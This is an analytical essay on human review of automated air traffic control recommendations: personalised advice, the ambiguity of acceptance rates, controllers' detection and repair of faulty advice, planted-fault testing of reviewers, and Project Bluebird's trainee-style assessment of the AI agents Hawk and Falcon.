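The argument for matching is strongest when several solutions are safe and nearly equal in cost. If a controller can turn either of two aircraft, there is little benefit in insisting on the one they wouldn't have chosen. Controllers also judge familiar solutions faster. The average difference in MUFASA was only a second, but controllers handle many conflicts in a shift and sometimes have very little time.

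Habits may also reflect knowledge that the planner lacks. For example, the retired Houston traffic managers disliked routes that clip a sector's corner. A learning system that picked up this preference would make better recommendations even if no one had specified the reason for it.

Westin and colleagues point out that a new aid is hard to introduce because controllers need to use it before they trust it, but won't use it until they do. They suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller's own style and gradually moving toward better solutions as trust grows. This might well increase use. But trust that the system earned by agreeing with controllers is poor evidence that it will be right when it disagrees, which is when the plan relies on that trust. Controllers should at least know when the system has begun to depart from their own style.

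### The case against it

Cocchioni and colleagues, who favour personalisation, warn that imitating individual controllers could make the whole system perform worse. They want developers to check personalised advice against the system's performance targets. Westin also raises an ethical concern, because matching advice to individual controllers can increase their trust regardless of how reliable the system is.

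Training a system to match a controller's decisions also makes it less useful as a second opinion. Donahue and colleagues' proof that two equally accurate judges can do better together assumes that their errors are independent, but a system trained this way reproduces the controller's mistakes too. If the controller habitually overlooks aircraft that are slowly catching up with others, the system's advice won't account for them either, and the controller will find it reasonable.

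Some of the guidelines encourage acceptance in ways that may reduce checking. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the operator has decided what to do. Westin argued for this timing on the grounds that later advice makes controllers question their own decision, while early advice lets them question the advice. But in the experiments with pilots and dispatchers, an early suggestion could change how people assessed the alternatives, and a controller who has not yet formed a view has less basis for questioning the advice.

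Controllers also have to take over aircraft from one another, and Westin and colleagues note that the receiving controller needs to understand what the previous one was doing and why. If every controller has a personal assistant that reinforces their own style, neighboring sectors may become harder to coordinate. Shared procedures avoid this, even if they are slightly inefficient.

A more limited kind of personalisation keeps much of the benefit. The planner would optimise within limits the controller sets openly, such as a minimum separation of eight miles. Cocchioni and colleagues propose a similar system that aims for the best solution, adjusts it to the controller's preferences where feasible and gives an explanation when it doesn't. An open setting is easier to check than a preference hidden in a network's weights, and a supervisor can see how much it reduces the plan's efficiency. In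 a system-wide plan, the equivalent might be a traffic manager's preference for ground delays over reroutes. It is unknown whether traffic managers have stable styles of this kind, because MUFASA and MAHALO tested only controllers working on single conflicts.

### What an acceptance rate means

An acceptance rate by itself measures neither the quality of the advice nor the quality of the human check. It combines both:

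acceptance rate = (share of good advice × share of good advice accepted) + (share of bad advice × share of bad advice accepted)

One observed number cannot determine the three unknown ones on the right (the shares of good and bad advice add up to one). Delta's figure of 86 percent for the Atlanta area is compatible with very different situations. Here are three that would each give 86 acceptances in 100:

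| | Good advice accepted | Good advice refused | Bad advice accepted | Bad advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, imperfect system | 86 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Reviewers who accept at random, same system | 74 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Perfect system, reviewers who refuse some good advice | 86 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, human review prevents 14 mistakes. In the second, it prevents two but rejects 12 good suggestions, and in the third it only does harm. A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the advice may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading it.

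The experiments show this ambiguity. All the advice in MUFASA was safe, yet acceptance differed by 18 points depending on whose solution it was. The five experienced controllers accepted nearly everything, including advice that some of them disagreed with. British controllers who watched the programs Hawk and Falcon judged individual clearances by their own knowledge of good control, and a developer can learn more from those judgements than from a count of acceptances.

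To separate the cases, somebody has to judge each recommendation, including the refused ones, without knowing how the reviewer responded. For a reroute, analysts could replay the day's traffic with and without the change, using the actual weather. They would also need to know what information the reviewer had at the time, because a recommendation can be reasonable to accept and still turn out badly.

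## Whether controllers notice and repair wrong recommendations

A controller or traffic manager who receives a wrong recommendation has to notice that it is wrong, find out why, and produce something better in the time left. People can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. In the three-flight example, suppose again that the forecast still limits the sector to two flights although the storm has gone, so flight A's six-minute detour achieves nothing. The traffic manager suspects the detour is pointless and refuses it, but doesn't trace the problem to the forecast. The planner still uses a capacity of two, so it switches to the next-best way to keep one flight out, a 14-minute detour for B. The plan is now worse because the traffic manager noticed the error without finding its cause. If the capacity were corrected to three, no flight would need a detour.

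People can also notice a conflict and still fail to resolve it. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (2025), 24 novices worked through six simulated 16-minute radar scenarios without advice. When they failed to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, they had mostly not noticed it, but with three aircraft they had typically seen the conflict and couldn't work out a plan. An alert could help people who overlook a conflict, but not those who have seen it and don't know how to resolve it.

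### Aids that miss a conflict

Much of the evidence from professional controllers concerns aids that detect conflicts and leave the solution to the person. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and share responsibility for separation. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. A result from one conflict is limited support for a general claim, but the participants were fully qualified controllers doing a version of their own job.

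An aid can miss a real conflict or raise a false alarm. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) compared these errors in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without any, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance showed a weak trend toward being worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts. Controllers also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect. They apparently sensed that it was unreliable, but this general doubt didn't prevent the drop in performance.

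The same two researchers published further results with certified controllers in 2010. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues tabulated these results for the FAA in *Separation Management* (2012). One version of the aid flagged two-thirds of the conflicts and gave no false alarms. Controllers did about as well with it as with no aid (the averages differed by 0.07 standard deviations). Another version flagged every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did better with this version than with no aid, by about half a standard deviation.

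An average near zero can hide a serious weakness. Suppose controllers without an aid catch 80 percent of conflicts. With the aid, they catch 95 percent of the two-thirds it flags. If their overall rate is still 80 percent, they must be catching only half of the conflicts it misses. (These figures are invented.)

A false alarm gives the controller something to check, but nothing on the screen points to a conflict the tool has missed, or to a flight that a planner wrongly left off its list. The lack of any cue to missed conflicts has probably contributed to real incidents. *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) looks for explanations of losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that occurred even though the conflict detection tool worked as designed. It suggests that time spent looking at the tool's potential conflicts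 may leave controllers less time to find others.

Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies, most of them outside air traffic control, and estimated that an aid improves performance once it is right more than 65 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, and only two of the 12 studies found any harm. The threshold refers to average performance, so even when a planner is right 98 percent of the time, the person checking it may miss most of its errors.

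### Advice that leads into another aircraft

Fitri Trapsilawati, working in Singapore, studied advice on how to resolve a conflict, which is closer to a recommendation as the term is used here. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) combines two of her experiments, whose 48 participants all had some air traffic control experience. They first worked with advice that was always right. Then the aid failed, for example by advising a climb that solved the original conflict but took the aircraft too close to another one. In the unreliable condition, one trial in six contained such a fault.

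The participants resolved many more conflicts with correct advice than with none, but their success rate fell sharply the first time the advice failed. The drop was much smaller for the half who also had a vertical display, which showed the altitudes of nearby aircraft from the side. A normal radar screen shows traffic only from above, so controllers must work out vertical conflicts from the altitude figures. The vertical display showed participants the third aircraft directly, so they could see where the advised climb would lead, though it didn't explain the aid's reasoning.

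Wickens summarises a larger body of research by comparing automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of a task a computer does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people perform when it fails. Two other experiments fit this pattern. In Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students had to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed, and those who normally had less automation resolved them faster. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment by the psychologist Arathi Sethumadhavan in which 72 people used a simple simulator with one of four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had been using more of it were worse at detecting collisions.

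Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, found an important exception. Their 192 participants had automation that highlighted conflicts, resolved them, or did both, and the automation failed once.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
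| Resolution | Resolution | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, participants also detected the failed resolution 23.6 seconds faster. But participants who had only highlighting, and resolved every conflict themselves, missed its failure most often. The tree comparison predicts the opposite, because highlighting automates less of the task. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to decide where to look.

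The amount of automation therefore matters less than whether the person has another way to find the problem. A second aid helps if it still works when the first one fails, but it can do harm if both fail together. A planner and a display that use the same outdated forecast would fail together, as in the third row of the table. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the display a different data source, but the two sources may then disagree, and the operator must decide which to believe.

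### Finding out why the advice is wrong

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) studied that situation in *Ecological interface design*. An ecological interface shows the physical limits on a task so that people can reason about unfamiliar problems themselves. Theirs was a solution-space diagram with shaded conflict zones. The main screen showed aircraft positions from radar, but the diagram used positions broadcast by the aircraft themselves, which field measurements have found can be wrong by up to 7.5 nautical miles.

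An error of this kind moves a shaded zone and can open a gap that looks safe. If the controller steers an aircraft into the gap, it will come too close to the aircraft that causes the zone. The controller could notice the error because the zone no longer points toward that other aircraft. With an error of 7.5 miles, the direction can be off by up to 30 degrees if the other aircraft is 15 miles away, but by less than 9 degrees at 50 miles, which Borst and colleagues judge too small for people to see.

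The display linked the two pictures to make the mismatch easier to find. Clicking on a shaded zone lit up the matching aircraft on the radar screen, and pointing at an aircraft lit up its zone. The participants were 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology who had all used the diagram before but had never worked as controllers. They monitored automated advice, rated how far they agreed with it, and had 30 seconds to accept or reject it before the automation carried it out.

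In complex traffic, the links significantly improved participants' detection and diagnosis of the faults. However, participants who had the links also tended to take control from the automation whether or not the data were faulty. Seeing the alternatives more clearly could have made them want to use those alternatives. The experiment's rules may also have contributed, because participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, so anyone who preferred their own solution had to use it then. Participants also knew that their task was to judge the advice, which probably made them more alert than a controller would be after months without a fault.

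Borst and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Burns with power-plant displays, which measured detection and diagnosis separately. People noticed a faulty sensor fastest when the display kept related information apart, but diagnosed it fastest and most accurately when the display combined the information most closely. A display that is good for noticing faults may be poor for diagnosing them, and a test that only counts refusals would not reveal the difference.

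### Intervening early or late

A controller who suspects a problem can act immediately on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and have less time to act. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, explored this choice with four active controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot. The participants discussed still radar pictures, with no time limit, from an imagined future in which pilots separate their own aircraft and controllers step in only when something goes wrong.

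In one incident, an aircraft reported that it was starting to climb and then lost its radio and altitude reporting near two crossing streams of traffic. Nobody knew its height or where it meant to land. One controller wanted to take charge of all the approaching aircraft, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". If every pilot had to report each maneuver before making it, the controller would get too many messages. If the controller took charge of only the nearest aircraft, he or she would not know what those behind them would do. A general warning was little use because nobody knew what the aircraft intended to do. In the end, the group asked whether it had to do anything.

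The controllers had to decide when to intervene, with how many aircraft, and how closely to direct each one. These decisions depended on each other. If they intervened early, they had to include many aircraft because it wasn't yet clear which were in danger, and that meant more work and delay. If they intervened late, they could include only a few and had to give them detailed instructions quickly.

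The geometry of a conflict adds to the time pressure. In the earlier example of two converging aircraft, a left turn of about 7 degrees by the eastbound one is initially enough to keep them five miles apart. If the controller spends two minutes checking the advice, the necessary turn is about 14 degrees, and after three minutes about 27. The controller knows more by then, but each extra minute makes the remaining solutions more disruptive.

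An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma of when to intervene, because somebody must choose its threshold. With a low threshold, the alarm goes off before the evidence is convincing, and with a high one, the controller takes over in the middle of a crisis. Experience may not help much either, because a successful early intervention prevents the event that would have shown whether it was necessary. After a close call, controllers may intervene earlier for a while, then gradually return to waiting when nothing seems to happen.

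Dekker and Woods recommend that the computer show the person how hard it is becoming to keep a plan working. For a storm plan, this could be a count of the routes still open, such as six at 2:00, three at 2:30 and one at 3:00, so that a traffic manager could step in before the last route closed. The proposal seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test it, and the computer can report such difficulty only if its model includes the cause. The experiment had six people discuss still pictures, which can show what makes the decision hard but not how often controllers would get it wrong.

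The dilemma is also different when a recommendation needs consent. In the imagined future, the aircraft continue with their own plans while the controller hesitates. With a system like SMART, if the controller hesitates, flights stay on their existing routes, which is safer if the recommendation is wrong but riskier if those routes lead into a storm.

### Three ways to repair a plan

The quickest repair is to go back to the old plan, which requires no diagnosis or new computation. But the old plan may be the problem. For the two converging aircraft, it leads into the conflict. In a joint plan, other flights may already have moved, so restoring one route can overload a sector.

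People can fix a route by editing it when they can see what is wrong, for example that it clips a sector corner. Editing more than doubled the share of reroutes that the retired Houston traffic managers found acceptable, but they were judging routes they had just changed themselves. People who draw routes by hand can also overlook better ones, as some pilots did in the flight-planning experiment.

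Changing a constraint and rerunning the planner keeps the computer's advantage in searching many routes. It is also the only one of these repairs that fixes the cause for every flight. Once the traffic manager changes the sector's capacity from two to three, later recommendations no longer depend on the old forecast. But the operator has to diagnose the problem correctly, and the system has to let the operator change the input. Dekker and Woods report that in one situation, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to direct each one. A traffic manager could do the same by closing a block of airspace in the planner.

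There is little direct evidence on how good repaired plans are. Trapsilawati measured whether participants resolved the conflict safely, and Griffiths and colleagues measured how quickly they did it. Neither measure shows whether the replacement cost more delay than necessary. Researchers could score a repair as

repair score = (cost of the wrong advice − cost of the repaired plan) / (cost of the wrong advice − cost of the best available plan)

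A perfect repair scores 1, and a repair no better than the bad advice scores 0. In the three-flight example, the wrong advice adds 6 minutes and the best plan adds none. Correcting the capacity scores 1. Refusing A's detour and letting the planner move B adds 14 minutes, so it scores (6 − 14) / 6, or about −1.3. Both responses would count as successful checks in a log of refusals, because the traffic manager stopped a bad recommendation each time.

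### When the check is worth having

Human review also has costs, because people refuse good recommendations. Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. The controller catches 70 percent of the bad ones and refuses 10 percent of the good ones. This stops 14 bad recommendations and lets 6 through, but it also loses 98 good ones. The check pays only if

14 × (cost of a bad recommendation) > 98 × (value of a good one)

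so a bad recommendation must cost more than seven times what a good one is worth. If each lost recommendation would have saved 10 minutes, the FAA's average for SMART reroutes, a bad one would have to cost more than 70 minutes. An overloaded sector that forces a ground stop could easily do so, while a slightly inefficient route would not. For separation, where a bad recommendation can bring two aircraft dangerously close, the condition is almost always met.

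The result depends heavily on how often controllers reject good recommendations. In the MUFASA experiment, they rejected about a quarter of their own earlier solutions. At that rate, the check would lose 245 good recommendations. To break even, the harm from a bad recommendation would have to be 17.5 times the benefit of a good one.

The threshold also depends on how good the controller's repairs are. If the controller replaces half of the refused good recommendations with something equally good, only 49 are lost, and the threshold falls from 7 to 3.5. If the replacement for a bad recommendation avoids only half of its harm, the threshold doubles. Making repairs easier could therefore improve human review as much as helping people notice more errors.

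A more suspicious controller isn't always a better reviewer. A colleague of the controller above who catches only half of the bad recommendations, but refuses just 2 percent of the good ones, would stop 10 bad ones and lose about 20 good ones. That checking is worthwhile if a bad recommendation does more than about twice as much harm as a good one does good. The more suspicious controller does better than this colleague only when the harm is more than about 20 times the benefit. An organisation should therefore decide how harmful each kind of error is before it tells its staff how critical to be.

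### Why rare errors are harder to catch

When the planner makes fewer bad recommendations, each refusal is less likely to be right. The next table varies the number of bad recommendations and keeps the controller's rates at 70 and 10 percent.

| Bad recommendations per 1,000 | Bad ones stopped | Good ones refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 13% |
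| 2 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 1.4% |

If two in every 1,000 recommendations are bad, refusals are worthwhile overall only if the harm from a bad recommendation is more than 71 times the benefit of a good one. A controller who learned how their refusals turned out would see that nearly all of them had been mistakes, and would reasonably start refusing less. They would then reject fewer good recommendations but probably also catch fewer bad ones, so the share of bad ones caught may not stay at 70 percent.

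People also look less at what they don't expect to change. In the model Wickens uses, people are more likely to look at part of a screen the more noticeable it is, the more often something happens there and the more it matters, and less likely the more effort looking takes. When errors are rare, only the frequency of events is lower, but Wickens notes that people seldom check a display at the edge of their view if little happens there, even if they consider it important.

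Rare errors also give people few chances to learn. If two in 1,000 recommendations are bad, someone who reviews ten a day sees a bad one about every 50 working days, and may never see the same kind twice. Meanwhile, their skill at planning without the computer can fade.

Direct evidence for the effect of reliability is weaker than these arguments suggest. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) tested about 190 people on a task with uncrewed vehicles, using either more or less reliable advice. Overall, reliability did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice, but people with the more transparent display rejected it less often when the advice was more reliable. The more transparent display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 94 percent but did not improve rejection of wrong advice. Trapsilawati's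 vertical display did help people at the first failure, possibly because it showed the traffic rather than more information about the advice.

Each person can experience a first failure only once, so researchers need many participants to measure how people respond to it. If they repeat the failure to get more data, people begin to expect it. Errors are therefore far more common in many experiments, including Trapsilawati's unreliable condition, than they would be in real operations, so these experiments probably overestimate how well people would catch them.

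### Testing the check with planted faults

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss faulty recommendations by planting some among real ones. If reviewers missed 10 percent of faults, the chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29 (4.7 percent). Catching all of 29 planted faults therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 10 percent.

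| Misses in the test | Faults needed to show a miss rate below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The organisation should fix the number of faults in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding faults until the result looks good. A stricter target needs a much longer test. With no misses, it takes 59 faults to show a miss rate below 5 percent and 299 to show one below 1 percent. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of faults has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, so one miss in a test of 29 doesn't prove poor checking.

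The assumption of independence is the weak point. If all 29 faults send an aircraft into the same kind of conflict, a person who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. The test then gives a lot of evidence about one kind of fault and very little about others. If 29 controllers each receive one fault, the result applies to the group's average, and a few controllers may still be much worse.

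The faults in a test must also be about as hard to catch as real ones. In an experiment with simulated ships, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) made the automated advice wrong more often on harder problems, because real automation plausibly behaves that way. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of easy faults and 50 percent of hard ones. If four-fifths of real faults are hard, reviewers will catch 59 percent of faults in real use, but a test in which four-fifths are easy would give a figure of 86 percent.

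Keeping the faults rare is also difficult. At a rate of 2 percent, a test with 29 faults needs 1,450 recommendations, which take about 16 hours to review at 40 seconds each. Putting all the faults into one session would be quicker but would put people on guard. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with one eight-minute phase of malfunctioning automation after two phases without malfunctions. Such a design can show how people cope with a run of faults, but it is less useful for finding out whether they would notice an isolated one on an ordinary day. Scattering the faults over many shifts is slower but more realistic.

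An organisation that plants faulty recommendations in live traffic needs a reliable way to cancel them. The system could withdraw a planted reroute as soon as the reviewer accepts it, before anyone sends it to an airline. Separation advice leaves only minutes to act, so a simulator is safer for testing it. The test should include good recommendations, so that it also measures false refusals. It should also include some faults in which the display uses the same wrong data as the planner. For each refusal, the organisation should record the reviewer's reason and the replacement plan. Otherwise, the test would count it as a success when a reviewer refuses a faulty recommendation for the wrong reason and then produces a worse plan.

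### Project Bluebird's assessment of AI agents

Project Bluebird has also tested its programs Hawk and Falcon with assessments for trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five-month basic course at NATS. The course has about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector, and the examination exercises stay hidden until the test. Each program controlled three half-hour simulations without help. Instructors graded every run and wrote reports, and a separate certified assessor then decided the overall result.

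| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee must be satisfactory in every skill to pass, so neither program passed. Carvell and colleagues did not assess radio communication or human factors, such as attitude to training, so even a pass would have covered only part of the course.

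Outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether advice is good, as the safety grades show. Falcon and Hawk both kept aircraft separated, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Ensuring separation means that aircraft will stay apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. A plan can succeed by luck, so analysts who only replayed the traffic to see whether anything went wrong would have counted these clearances as good.

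Carvell and colleagues also checked how well instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by the programs. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The instructors agreed with each other about as much when scoring the programs as when scoring the trainees. Agreement was far better than chance, but experts can still reasonably disagree, so a planted-fault test should use faults that several experts have independently judged to be wrong.

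The assessment tested the programs rather than people's ability to supervise them. The instructors' only task was to find weaknesses, and they could write their reports afterward instead of having to accept or refuse each clearance in seconds while managing other traffic. The researchers planted no known errors, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people would miss one. The results do show that experts can diagnose faults well enough for developers to act on them. After the first round, the developers changed Hawk to spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning grade rose. Those changes took months, but a controller supervising Hawk would have only minutes to correct a wrong recommendation.
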